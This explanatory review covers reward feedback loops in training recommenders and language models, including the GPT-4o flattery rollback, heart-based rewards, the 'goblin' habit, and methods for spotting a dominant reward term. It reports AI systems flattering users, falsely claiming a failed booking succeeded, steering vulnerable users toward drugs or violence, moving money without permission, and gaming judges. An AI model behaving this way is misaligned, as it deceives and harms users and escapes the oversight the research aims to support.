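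In the first of two simple tests, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the intended answer is zero for each. But predicting more than 0.5 for one makes the other less variable at the next step, which lowers future errors. In the second test, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Defecting raises the current reward by 0.5 but lowers the next reward by 1. Because the discount factor is 0, only the immediate reward should count in training, so the agent should defect.

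Ordinary gradient-based learners passed both tests. Many failed when Krueger and colleagues kept the reward the same but added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that had improved their own future data scored better, so they were copied more often. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent replacement.

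The failure can also occur without an outer training loop. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, failed in three of five runs on the second test, with the agent cooperating 80–90% of the time. An agent that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so cooperation tends to coincide with the reward from the previous step's cooperation. The value estimates then attribute that reward to the current action.

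The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so a learner that improves the future data in one copy leaves the benefit to the next learner. In the two tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary learners, except in small populations with very frequent replacement, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

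Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing users an article made them more interested in similar ones, and types of user who disliked what they saw visited less often. Population-based training improved accuracy and caused larger changes in both users' interests and the mix of users. The extra change appeared only at accuracies above 60%, which suggests weak learners can't exploit the incentive. One type of user typically dominated the audience within a few hundred steps.

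Context swapping did not work well in this simulation, so the evidence for it comes only from the two simple tests. The recommender result depends on the researchers' assumptions about users. It shows that a change of training method can strengthen an existing loop, but not how strong such loops are among real users.

### Simulated shoppers and real viewers

Recent simulations disagree about what happens to individuals. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) finds that most recommenders broaden what each person buys while concentrating demand across the whole population. Both can happen at once. If ten customers each buy two niche products that nobody else buys, and recommendations lead all of them to add the same bestseller, each customer buys three products instead of two, but the bestseller accounts for a third of all sales.

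*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reports a less favourable result for individuals, whose consumption becomes less varied over time with every recommender and dataset tested. The study periodically retrains the recommenders on real datasets and holds constant how often people follow the recommendations.

All such results depend on how the simulated people respond. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) uses language models with personas and memories as users, to try to make the responses more realistic. A language model may still react to recommendations differently from a person, so these simulations need to be checked against human behaviour. The paper also cites earlier simulations in which repeated retraining amplified the advantage of popular items.

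Experiments with people have found weaker effects than the theory might suggest. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that used a copy of the YouTube interface and varied how partisan its recommendations were. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on attitudes. Jiang and colleagues also cite a 2015 study of Facebook by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, which found that people's own choices contributed more to echo chambers than the algorithm did.

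The YouTube result is evidence against rapid changes in political views, but weaker evidence against slow ones. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, participants watched for an average of 23 minutes before the final survey. If each session multiplied a small leaning by 1.01, no experiment of this length could detect the change, but a year of daily sessions would make the leaning about 38 times as strong.

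A recommender's reward usually depends on what people click and watch, and the altered recommendations changed what participants watched. A feedback loop can therefore form through viewing habits even if nobody's opinions change. To measure the loop's gain, an experiment would have to retrain the recommender on the altered viewing data, show people the new recommendations, and repeat both steps several times.

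## Feedback in language-model products: flattery, goblins and repeated revision

Chatbot companies collect user reactions much as recommender systems collect clicks. Some developers turn a thumbs-up or a heart on an answer into a reward term for the next version of the model. Developers also train new models on answers that older models wrote, and some agents revise their own work after seeing how people responded to it. Any of these practices could create a feedback loop, but odd behavior in a product doesn't prove that one exists.

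### The flattering update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. OpenAI responded on Sunday night by changing the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

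OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In a second account three days later, OpenAI blamed a combination of changes for weakening the primary reward signal, which it believes had kept flattery in check. The changes included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory, and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. The company thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift toward flattery, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

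Changes that pass their tests individually can fail in combination. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the primary signal, and each of three changes adds 0.4 to the flattering answer's score. The honest answer still scores 0.6 higher with any one change, but the flattering answer scores 0.2 higher with all three.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It published neither the weights nor a comparison run without the ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the new term.

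OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users in a small trial seemed to like it. Such trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, so the trial partly repeated the measurement that had just become a reward. A model trained to earn good ratings should do well on a count of ratings, whatever else has gone wrong, and the same problem can affect any reward based on users' reactions. OpenAI has since said that it will test for flattery before each launch and treat problems of this kind as grounds for holding a model back.

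A feedback loop through users would have required OpenAI to train another version on people's ratings of the flattering model, but OpenAI withdrew that model within days. Ratings influenced the training once and the decision to launch once. Flattery may have reinforced itself during training as flattering answers became more common among the rollouts, but OpenAI released no training curves that would show this. The case is good evidence that a primary term can lose influence without anyone intending it, but weak evidence of growth from round to round.

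### Hearts, goodbyes and gullible users

A live test at Meta shows more clearly what a reward term based on user reactions does at different weights. Users of Meta's chatbot can add a heart to a message, and about one message in 1,000 gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on a million examples to predict which answers would get a heart. They used its prediction as a reward alongside helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). Three versions of the model differed only in the weight of the predicted heart, and each answered at least a million prompts from real users.

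| Weight of predicted heart | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The gain is well established at a weight of 0.3 but uncertain at 0.1, where the 95% interval is about 1% to 19%.

The model said "bye" more often because users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model learned to close conversations early and asked about half as many follow-up questions. At the highest reward weight, it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user continued the conversation.

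The goodbyes probably added very few hearts. Per 100,000 answers, the version with the highest weight received about 28 extra hearts and wrote about 2,080 extra answers containing "bye". If those answers still got hearts at twice the average rate, they would account for only about two of the 28. Most of the gain must have come from something else, most likely the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues identify as the main change. The most visible effect of a reward term can therefore contribute almost nothing to its score.

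Han and colleagues report one round of this training. In a second round, the classifier would learn from reactions to the altered model. Its training data would include more messages with "bye" that received hearts, but also more that didn't, so its bias toward the word wouldn't necessarily grow. If users got tired of being dismissed, the bias would shrink. The model could still say "bye" more often after each round if training started from the previous round's policy, because even a constant bias would then add to the earlier increases.

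In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model over many rounds of feedback from simulated users. In each round, the users talked to the latest model and rated it thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the ratings were used to train the next version. The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, was safety-trained and almost always behaved well, but within a few rounds it was doing serious harm. For example, when a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell the user that the booking had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it.

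In the most worrying experiment, only 2% of the users in therapy-like conversations would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them to go ahead with drug use or violence, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Average approval hardly reveals this kind of targeting, because it would rise by only two percentage points even if all of those users switched from a thumbs-down to a thumbs-up. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

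Neither remedy worked well. Adding safety examples, even as three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behavior, although it improved scores on the standard tests. Williams and colleagues then tried having a second model remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

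The feedback loop in these experiments is between the policy and its training data. The simulated users follow fixed instructions, and the researchers wrote the instructions that make some users exploitable. The results are good evidence that the policy will learn to find such users if they exist, but can't be used to estimate how many there are. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one of their four settings was unrealistic.

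Later work with newer models gives more mixed results. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that a simulated audience would prefer. The share of messages with harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons with the untrained models, usually by no more than a percentage point or two. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, and the simulated audience preferred them to the untrained model's posts 57.5% of the time. Llama's posts also became more popular, but disinformation in them fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. El and Zou trained each model for a single pass, so these results, too, show what the reward favours rather than the effect of a feedback loop.

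### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a sillier habit in much more detail. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The model was using the creatures as metaphors. The increase didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when staff and users noticed a larger one.

The first clue was that goblin mentions were concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT offered. This personality, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so goblins were mentioned about 78 times as often per response with the Nerdy personality as without it.

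OpenAI then compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This percentage measures how widespread the preference was, not how strong it was, but even a slight preference can determine an update when the other reward terms don't vary.

OpenAI describes a loop of five steps:

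1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The word becomes more common in rollouts.
4. Developers use rollouts for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.
5. The model produces the word even more readily.

The audit supports the first two steps, and mention rates during training support the third. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", which supports the fourth. The search also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

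The fifth step is where the loop would close, and OpenAI reports no experiment that isolates it. A simple model shows what it would take. Let q be the share of answers that contain the word, and suppose that a share s of the next model's examples come from the current model. Selection by reward makes the word k times as common in the chosen answers as in all answers. If the other examples never contain the word, and the next model uses it as often as its examples do, then

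q′ = skq

so the loop gain is sk while the word is rare. If half the examples are reused answers and selection triples the word's frequency, the gain is 1.5 and the goblins multiply. Without selection the gain is 0.5 and they halve with each generation. In this model, copying alone can't make a habit grow, but it can keep one alive for several generations after the reward that started it has gone.

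### Goblins without the Nerdy personality

Training applied the Nerdy reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but goblins also appeared without that prompt. When OpenAI tracked both conditions during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. This would happen if training raised the word's score by the same amount under every prompt, because that multiplies its odds by the same factor everywhere. A habit can therefore spread to other settings within reinforcement learning, before anyone reuses an answer, so the spread alone is not evidence for the five-step loop.

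How far a model's habit spreads to other prompts seems to depend on the prompt under which the model learned it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned two small models on four habits, one of which was mentioning goblins, under 15 different system prompts. The goblin habit spread to most other prompts when a model learned it under "You are a helpful assistant", but remained limited to the training prompt when learned under some stranger prompts. Across 120 fine-tuned models, habits spread less when the model's internal representation of the training prompt was further from its representation of its default character. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

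An experiment supports this explanation. The researchers first trained a model to answer the same way with a playful prompt as with no prompt, then taught it a habit. Flattery had been 26.0 percentage points more common under the training prompt than elsewhere, and this first step reduced the gap to 5.6 points. The gap for goblins fell only from 61.9 to 51.3 points. A nerdy assistant is still an assistant, so its habits might carry over to other prompts, though these experiments taught the goblin habit by imitation and used models far smaller than OpenAI's.

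OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 launched without the personality but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without it. The feedback loop could explain the increase, since the fine-tuning data contained goblins. But OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause of the goblins, so the reward that favoured creatures may still have influenced the model's training. Either would have been enough to cause the increase, and the published figures can't separate their effects.

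Separating the effect of the reward from that of the reused answers would take a run that keeps the reward but replaces those answers with ones from a model that predates the habit. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) uses this kind of comparison on small models that keep updating their weights on text as they process it. When a model learned from text that its own updated weights had written, it repeated itself almost constantly. For comparison, the original weights wrote all the text and a separate copy learned from it. This removed 98.3% of the damage in a model with 125 million parameters and 98.8% in one with 760 million. The separate copy also learned from generated text, and in one test it moved further from its starting weights than the damaged model did, so nearly all the harm must have come from the feedback. OpenAI's account of the goblins contains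 no comparably direct evidence, so the loop there is plausible but unproven.

### Why deleting the examples may not work

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already trained, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool Codex to suppress mentions of goblins.

Filtering can be unreliable. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, published in June 2026, Engels, Nanda and their team tried to trace several traits of Gemini models to the training examples that caused them. These traits included a tendency to doubt that the year was really 2026 and blackmail in a highly contrived test. The team fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts that the developers of another model, Olmo 3, had used. Both traits appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the example answers, but largely didn't when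 the answers came from Olmo's own training data.

The team then looked for the responsible examples. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, one of the two answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's removed the confusion about dates, but deleting the prompts altogether had almost no effect. The same was true of blackmail and 540 role-play prompts.

When answers showing a trait are deleted, the model seems to generalise from the thousands of Gemini answers that remain. A replacement answer gives it a specific example of different behaviour. The team isn't sure whether the remaining answers contain mild versions of the trait or whether the model infers a whole character from them. One exception to the pattern is Gemini's tendency to express distress when repeatedly told it is wrong, which hardly depended on who wrote the answers.

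Mentions of goblins should be easier to filter out than a disposition to blackmail, because a program can find every instance of a word. The playful style that came with the word is harder to find, and a model that has learned that style may mention pigeons instead. Replacing the affected answers with plainer ones would probably work better than deleting them.

Anthropic reports that a teacher model can pass a trait to a student model through data that has no apparent connection to the trait. Neither classifiers nor people reading the examples could detect any sign of it, so a filter would have nothing to remove. The trait passed only when both models had the same base. For example, a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano influenced a student with the same base but not one based on Qwen2.5. The Gemini results must have another cause, because the teacher and student there started from different parameters.

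Answers reused as training examples may matter more than the goblin story suggests. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, by the same Google DeepMind team, reports that most of the safety-related traits examined in Gemini seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, with little from reinforcement learning. The team warns against assuming that this holds for other companies' models. If it does, a trait that a reward created in one generation could reach the next mainly through training examples, long after the developers had corrected the reward.

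### Loops with no training at all

Feedback can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan et al., 2024) studies agents that see the results of their earlier actions in their context, the text a model reads before it answers. The paper distinguishes two processes. In output refinement, the agent keeps revising a piece of work. An agent trying to increase engagement on Twitter may reread its earlier tweets and make the next version more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity. In policy refinement, the agent changes its approach when something blocks it. An agent paying an invoice may find too little money in the account and move funds from another one without permission.

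In the Twitter loop, feedback passes through the model's context, where each tweet becomes the starting point for the next. Suppose the agent writes two variations on its last tweet, keeps the more engaging one and repeats. If engagement and controversy have a correlation of 0.3 among the variations, the tweet it keeps is on average 0.17 standard deviations more controversial than the previous one. The change from one revision would be almost impossible to notice, but ten revisions would add up to 1.7 standard deviations. Controversy grows by a constant average amount each round, as in a loop with a gain of exactly 1 and a steady input, so the growth neither accelerates nor levels off. Pan and colleagues argue that tests on fixed sets of prompts miss such effects because they stop after one response.

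*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) examines the same process in essay editing. One language model, the judge, scores an essay against a rubric and suggests improvements, and another, the author, rewrites it. Neither is told that the other is a model. People score the essays separately. Over repeated rounds, the judge's scores improved while the human scores stagnated or declined. This is stronger evidence than an engagement figure from a simulated audience, because the human scores show that the essays weren't getting better. A comparison with the same number of independent drafts would show how much of the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores comes from repeated revision and how much from selecting the essays the judge scores highest.

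Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so their results are a poor guide to how strongly today's agents drift. Later work suggests that revision can help if the model revises its instructions. In *Specification Self-Correction* (2025), models exploited a flaw in their instructions 50–70% of the time in creative writing and coding tasks. After they criticised their own work and rewrote the instructions, exploitation typically fell by more than 90%. These tests used a planted flaw and had no audience, so they don't show that the method would restrain an agent that keeps pursuing engagement.

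Because the weights stay fixed, clearing the context stops this kind of loop, unless the agent has saved its revised work somewhere it will read again.

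## Detecting that one term dominates

Staff and users noticed ChatGPT's mentions of goblins before OpenAI traced them to a reward. A developer can often find a dominant term sooner, and the easiest checks require only the reward formula.

### What the formula implies

A weighted sum sets a rate of exchange between its terms, and the designer can check whether that rate is acceptable. Knox and colleagues made this kind of comparison for autonomous driving in 2023. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 1,000 points for a crash. A car that crashes every 1,100 kilometres nets 100 points over that distance, so it scores higher than a car that stays parked. A designer who would tolerate at most one crash per million kilometres needs a penalty of at least a million points.

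When every term is worth 0 or 1, the designer can list all the combinations, and three terms give only eight. With equal weights for accuracy, format and length, a short, well-formatted wrong answer scores 2 and a long, badly formatted correct answer scores 1, an ordering many designers would immediately reject.

The formula doesn't show how hard each term is to earn. A million-point penalty for crashing expresses the right preference, but a car that is still learning crashes so often that it would learn to stay in the garage. Sampling the untrained model shows the risk better. In the runs where Li and colleagues put 90% of the weight on correctness, the two Qwen models started at about 7% and 5% accuracy. An honest attempt therefore earned about 0.06 or less for correctness on average, while any answer that took the shortcut earned 0.1. This comparison would have indicated a risk before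 all four runs, including the one that didn't collapse.

### Searching for loops that earn reward

If an environment is small enough to list its states, a program can search it for loops with a positive total reward. The Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, does this if it looks for the highest total instead of the lowest. It gives every state a total of 0, then makes repeated passes through all the moves. For each move, it adds the move's reward to the total of the state where the move starts. If the sum is higher than the total of the state the move leads to, it replaces that total. In an environment with n states, a path that never repeats a state has at most n − 1 moves, so if any total still rises in the nth pass, some loop has a positive total reward.

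In the earlier example, moving right between two neighbouring squares earned 2 and moving left earned −1. The first pass gives the right square a total of 2 and the left square a total of 1. The second pass raises them to 3 and 2, so the program has found a loop. With the potential-based bonus, moving left earns −4. The right square reaches 2 in the first pass, and nothing changes in the second.

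A positive loop can be legitimate, since a robot that cleans the same floor every day should keep earning reward for it. Searching with only the auxiliary terms narrows the list to loops that are positive without the task reward.

Most environments have too many states for this. A rougher check is to search saved rollouts for places the agent returned to and add up the auxiliary reward it collected in between. This can't find a loop that no rollout has entered, such as the boat's loop in the lagoon before the agent discovered it. It also fails when states never repeat exactly, as with the animated water in *Pokémon Red*. For written answers, the equivalent is to copy a step or sentence several times and score the answer again. If the score rises, the model can earn more reward by padding its answers.

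### Logging terms and whole profiles

Once training starts, the easiest useful check is to plot each term separately, because the total can't show the order in which the terms change. In most of Li and colleagues' failed runs, the auxiliary reward rose before correctness fell, so its curve gives some warning. They also trained models on three rewards at once, for correct, short and negative answers. When the rewards were simply added together, the models first became brief and then switched to negative answers, and accuracy fell to about 4–5% of what training on correctness alone achieved.

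The plots need frequent points. In Yuan and colleagues' case of reward-profile collapse, accuracy fell by almost two thirds within five training steps.

Averages can still hide which properties occur together in the same answer. If 40% of answers are correct and 60% are short, all the correct answers might be short, or none of them. Counting complete profiles, such as "wrong, well formatted, short", shows how many correct answers are short. The table shows the share of correct answers from Qwen3-1.7B by length, where short means under 200 tokens. The figures for long answers are approximate.

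| Training | Correct and short | Correct and long |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 6% |
| Correctness alone | 4.3% | 27% |
| Correctness plus brevity | 11.9% | 0% |

A developer who tracked only the answers that earned both rewards would have judged the collapsed model the best of the three. Its guesses were always short and sometimes right, but it no longer produced long correct solutions.

The number of profiles grows quickly with the number of terms, and five terms worth 0 or 1 give 32. A continuous score has to be split into ranges before profiles can be counted. None of these counts helps if the correctness check accepts wrong answers.

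### Each term's share of the variance

The plots don't show each term's share of the variance. If the terms are correlated, that share is

shareₖ = Cov(wₖrₖ, R) / Var(R)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. The shares always add up to 1 because the terms sum to R, so their covariances with R sum to the covariance of R with itself, which is its variance.

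Suppose a group of eight answers has three terms, each with a weight of 1:

| Number of answers | Correctness | Format | Brevity | Total | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The total R has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. For correctness, the mean of rₖR is 0.25 and the product of the means of rₖ and R is 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, so the covariance is −0.125. Dividing by the variance gives a share of −50%. The shares for format and brevity are 50% and 100%. Correctness has the same weight as the other terms, but its negative share means that this update makes correct answers less likely.

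The replicator equation gives the shares a more direct meaning. Since a behaviour's probability xₐ changes at a rate of xₐ times its advantage, fₐ − φ, the average of any property tₐ changes at the rate

Σ xₐtₐ(fₐ − φ) = Cov(t, R)

The growth rate is Var(R) when t is the total reward, and a term's covariance with R when t is that weighted term. A term's share is therefore the part of the growth in total reward that comes through that term. In the example, the total grows at a rate of 0.25 while the correctness term shrinks at a rate of 0.125. This holds only approximately for ordinary policy gradients, which add the extra factor for common behaviours.

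With GRPO, developers should compute each term's share of the reward variance within each group, then average the shares over the groups where the reward varies. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and brevity a weight of 0.1. In 60 of 100 groups, no answers are correct and half earn the brevity reward. In the other 40, half the answers are correct and brevity doesn't vary. Adding up the variances first gives brevity a share of only 1.5%, because its weight is small. Averaging the shares gives 60%, which is closer to brevity's influence on training because GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation. For a method that doesn't, 1.5% would be the right figure.

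Variance shares are misleading once one term has completely taken over. In the collapsed Qwen3-1.7B, nearly every answer was short, so brevity hardly varied and correctness accounted for nearly all the variance. Anyone who looked only at the shares at that point would conclude that correctness dominated. Detecting the takeover requires reading the shares alongside plots of the terms, from the start of training.

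### Influence over long episodes

A robot's action now can affect a reward many steps later, which a variance share calculated from immediate rewards ignores. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, dealt with this by learning a separate value function for each reward term. Many agents already learn Q(s, a), the return they expect after taking action a in state s. Because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values,

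Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + … + wₙQₙ(s, a)

where Qₖ is the expected return from term k alone under the current policy. The network produces n numbers instead of one, each number learns from its own term by the usual rule, and the policy improves on their weighted sum. Since the weights stay outside the separate estimates, a designer can also see how the current policy would score under other weights without learning the estimates again.

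The method shows, for example, a simulated spacecraft's expected return from landing and its expected loss from using fuel. But a term can have a large expected return without affecting decisions, so MacGlashan and colleagues define a term's influence in a state as the distance between the best action with the term and the best action without it.

Suppose an agent steers by choosing a number a, and three terms have these values:

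- progress: −10(a − 0.5)²
- comfort: −a²
- staying on the road: 100, whatever a is

| Term removed | Best action | Influence of that term |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | – |
| Progress | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Comfort | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Staying on the road | 0.45 | 0.00 |

The reward for staying on the road contributes by far the most value but has no influence, because the agent receives it whichever way it steers. The comfort term has little influence because the progress term outweighs it. Finding the best policy again without each term would take a lot of computation, so in practice MacGlashan and colleagues compare the direction of the next policy update with and without the term.

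Learning a separate value for each reward term is harder than learning one value for their total. On eight simulated control tasks, a simple version of this method did significantly worse than the ordinary algorithm, soft actor-critic. Soft actor-critic keeps two value networks and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating value. Taking the lower estimate for each term separately is too pessimistic. If one network predicts 5 and 3 for two terms and the other predicts 4 and 6, their totals are 8 and 10, but the lower estimates for each term, 4 and 3, add up to 7. Taking every estimate from the network with the lower total, and adding a method for handling conflicting gradients, raised performance to the level of soft actor-critic or slightly above it.

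The estimates describe the current policy, so a term's influence early in training may not reflect how much it will matter later. An agent that has never reached the goal has learned to expect no goal reward, so that term has little influence however large it is. MacGlashan and colleagues use this kind of information to find terms that discourage exploration and introduce them gradually into the policy's decisions.

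GRPO doesn't learn a value function, but a developer can still delete one term and recalculate the advantages. In the group of eight above, deleting the brevity term leaves every answer with a total of 1, so the group produces no update. Deleting the format term raises the advantage of the correct answers from −1 to 0.58. This takes almost no extra compute, because the program has already scored every term.

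### A short training run for each term

All the checks during training can detect a takeover only once it has begun. Li and colleagues instead train a separate copy of the same untrained policy briefly on each term alone, measure how far each copy has moved from the starting policy, and then discard the copies. Each copy trained for 300 updates with smaller batches than the main runs, so it used about 7.5% as many rollouts as a full run.

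The measure is the reverse KL divergence per token. The trained probe generates answers to 256 new prompts. For each token, the probability under the probe is divided by the probability under the original policy, and the logarithms of these ratios are averaged over all tokens. Forward KL instead uses answers generated by the original policy and inverts the ratio.

| Model | Auxiliary reward | Reverse KL: auxiliary | Reverse KL: correctness | Forward KL: auxiliary | Forward KL: correctness |
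|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Short answer | 3.47 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1.7B | Negative answer | 4.25 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 4B | Short answer | 4.18 | 1.01 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| 4B | Negative answer | 1.46 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 1.7B | Under 60 ms | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1.7B | Under 3 ms | 1.11 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 4B | Under 60 ms | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| 4B | Under 3 ms | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

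Reverse KL showed the auxiliary probes moving 2.8 to 23 times as far as the correctness probes in mathematics, and 12 to 21 times as far in programming. Forward KL showed no difference for the smaller model with the brevity reward, and for the larger model it wrongly showed the correctness probes moving farther.

Forward KL misses the shortcuts because the original policy almost never writes them. Suppose training raises a shortcut's probability to 50% and scales down everything else equally. The divergences for a whole answer then depend on how common the shortcut was before:

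| Original probability of the shortcut | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 1 in a million | 6.21 | 0.69 |
| 1 in a billion | 9.67 | 0.69 |

Measured on answers from the original policy, ordinary behaviour has become half as likely, which gives a forward KL of about log 2, or 0.69. We can't tell from those answers where the other half of the probability went. Li and colleagues prove more generally that if the new policy keeps a share 1 − ε of the old one and puts the rest into a new behaviour, forward KL is at most −log(1 − ε), however strange that behaviour is. Reverse KL has no such limit, but forward KL is the better measure when a policy stops doing something it used to do.

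Dividing by the number of tokens strongly affects the result for the brevity reward. If the probes' answers were about as long as those of the fully trained models, the smaller model's brevity probe moved about 31 per answer (3.47 × 9 tokens) and its correctness probe about 95 (0.29 × 328 tokens). Without the division, the correctness term would have looked suspicious instead. A reward that shortens answers may therefore score high per token partly because it shortens them. This objection doesn't apply in the same way to the negative-answer reward, where the gap was even larger for the smaller model.

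The ranking was right in all eight comparisons, but the smallest gap, 2.8, isn't large compared with the apparent variation between runs. On each model, the two correctness probes in mathematics differ by a factor of 1.6 to 1.9, although they used the same reward. The numbers also can't serve as a fixed alarm level, because correctness in mathematics moved the larger model further (1.01) than either auxiliary reward did in programming.

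The explanation for the method is also incomplete. A fully trained probe should move far only if the behaviour it learned was rare before training. But 64% of the smaller model's programs already exited within 3 milliseconds, and the probe for that reward still moved 16 times as far as the correctness probe. Perhaps it learned an unusual way of exiting quickly. If a harmful shortcut is common and looks ordinary, low drift would be weak evidence that the reward term is safe. Li and colleagues assume that at least one term has no rare shortcut, and they warn that low drift doesn't guarantee that a term matches the true goal.

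Reading a few dozen answers from each probe would add useful evidence with little effort. For example, a reader can see without computing a divergence that a maths model has started answering in nine tokens.

### Finding the step where it began

Developers need to know when a training run went wrong so that they can return to an earlier copy of the model. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built test cases for detecting that point. In rubric-based training, a language model judge scores each answer against written criteria. The judge's biases are usually hidden, so they planted known ones. One judge gave an ordinary score, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if an answer had a particular feature, such as certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a rigid three-part format. They trained Qwen3-4B on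 the sum of the two scores.

The bonus is an auxiliary term that rewards a feature the designer doesn't want. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight combinations of feature and task. In the other two, the feature was probably too rare for the model to discover in time.

Wang and colleagues date the onset by requiring two conditions at once. The average bonus must exceed a threshold between 0.08 and 0.12, which means that about 16–24% of answers receive it, and the feature must appear in at least 15–30% of the answers with nearly perfect scores. They try 12 pairs of thresholds and choose the step that comes up most often. The earliest and latest candidates were less than 50 steps apart in five of the six runs. For the format bonus on instruction-following, they ranged from step 301 to step 443 because that takeover was gradual.

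A designer who added the auxiliary term deliberately can calculate both signals from ordinary logs. The dates also show what made some takeovers start early:

| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Onset step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Following instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
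| Health questions | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |

The odds ratio is calculated from the first 60 steps, before any takeover. It divides the odds that a successful answer has the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one has it. If the feature appears in 20 of 100 successes and 10 of 100 failures, the odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and the ratio is 2.25. On both tasks, features associated with success took over sooner, probably because training on the task also made them more common. There were only six runs, but the order was the same on both tasks.

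After the onset, the shortcut's frequency usually rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. Format was again the exception, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. Wang and colleagues think the format was hard to produce. The untrained model produced it 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with 95–100% for the other features.

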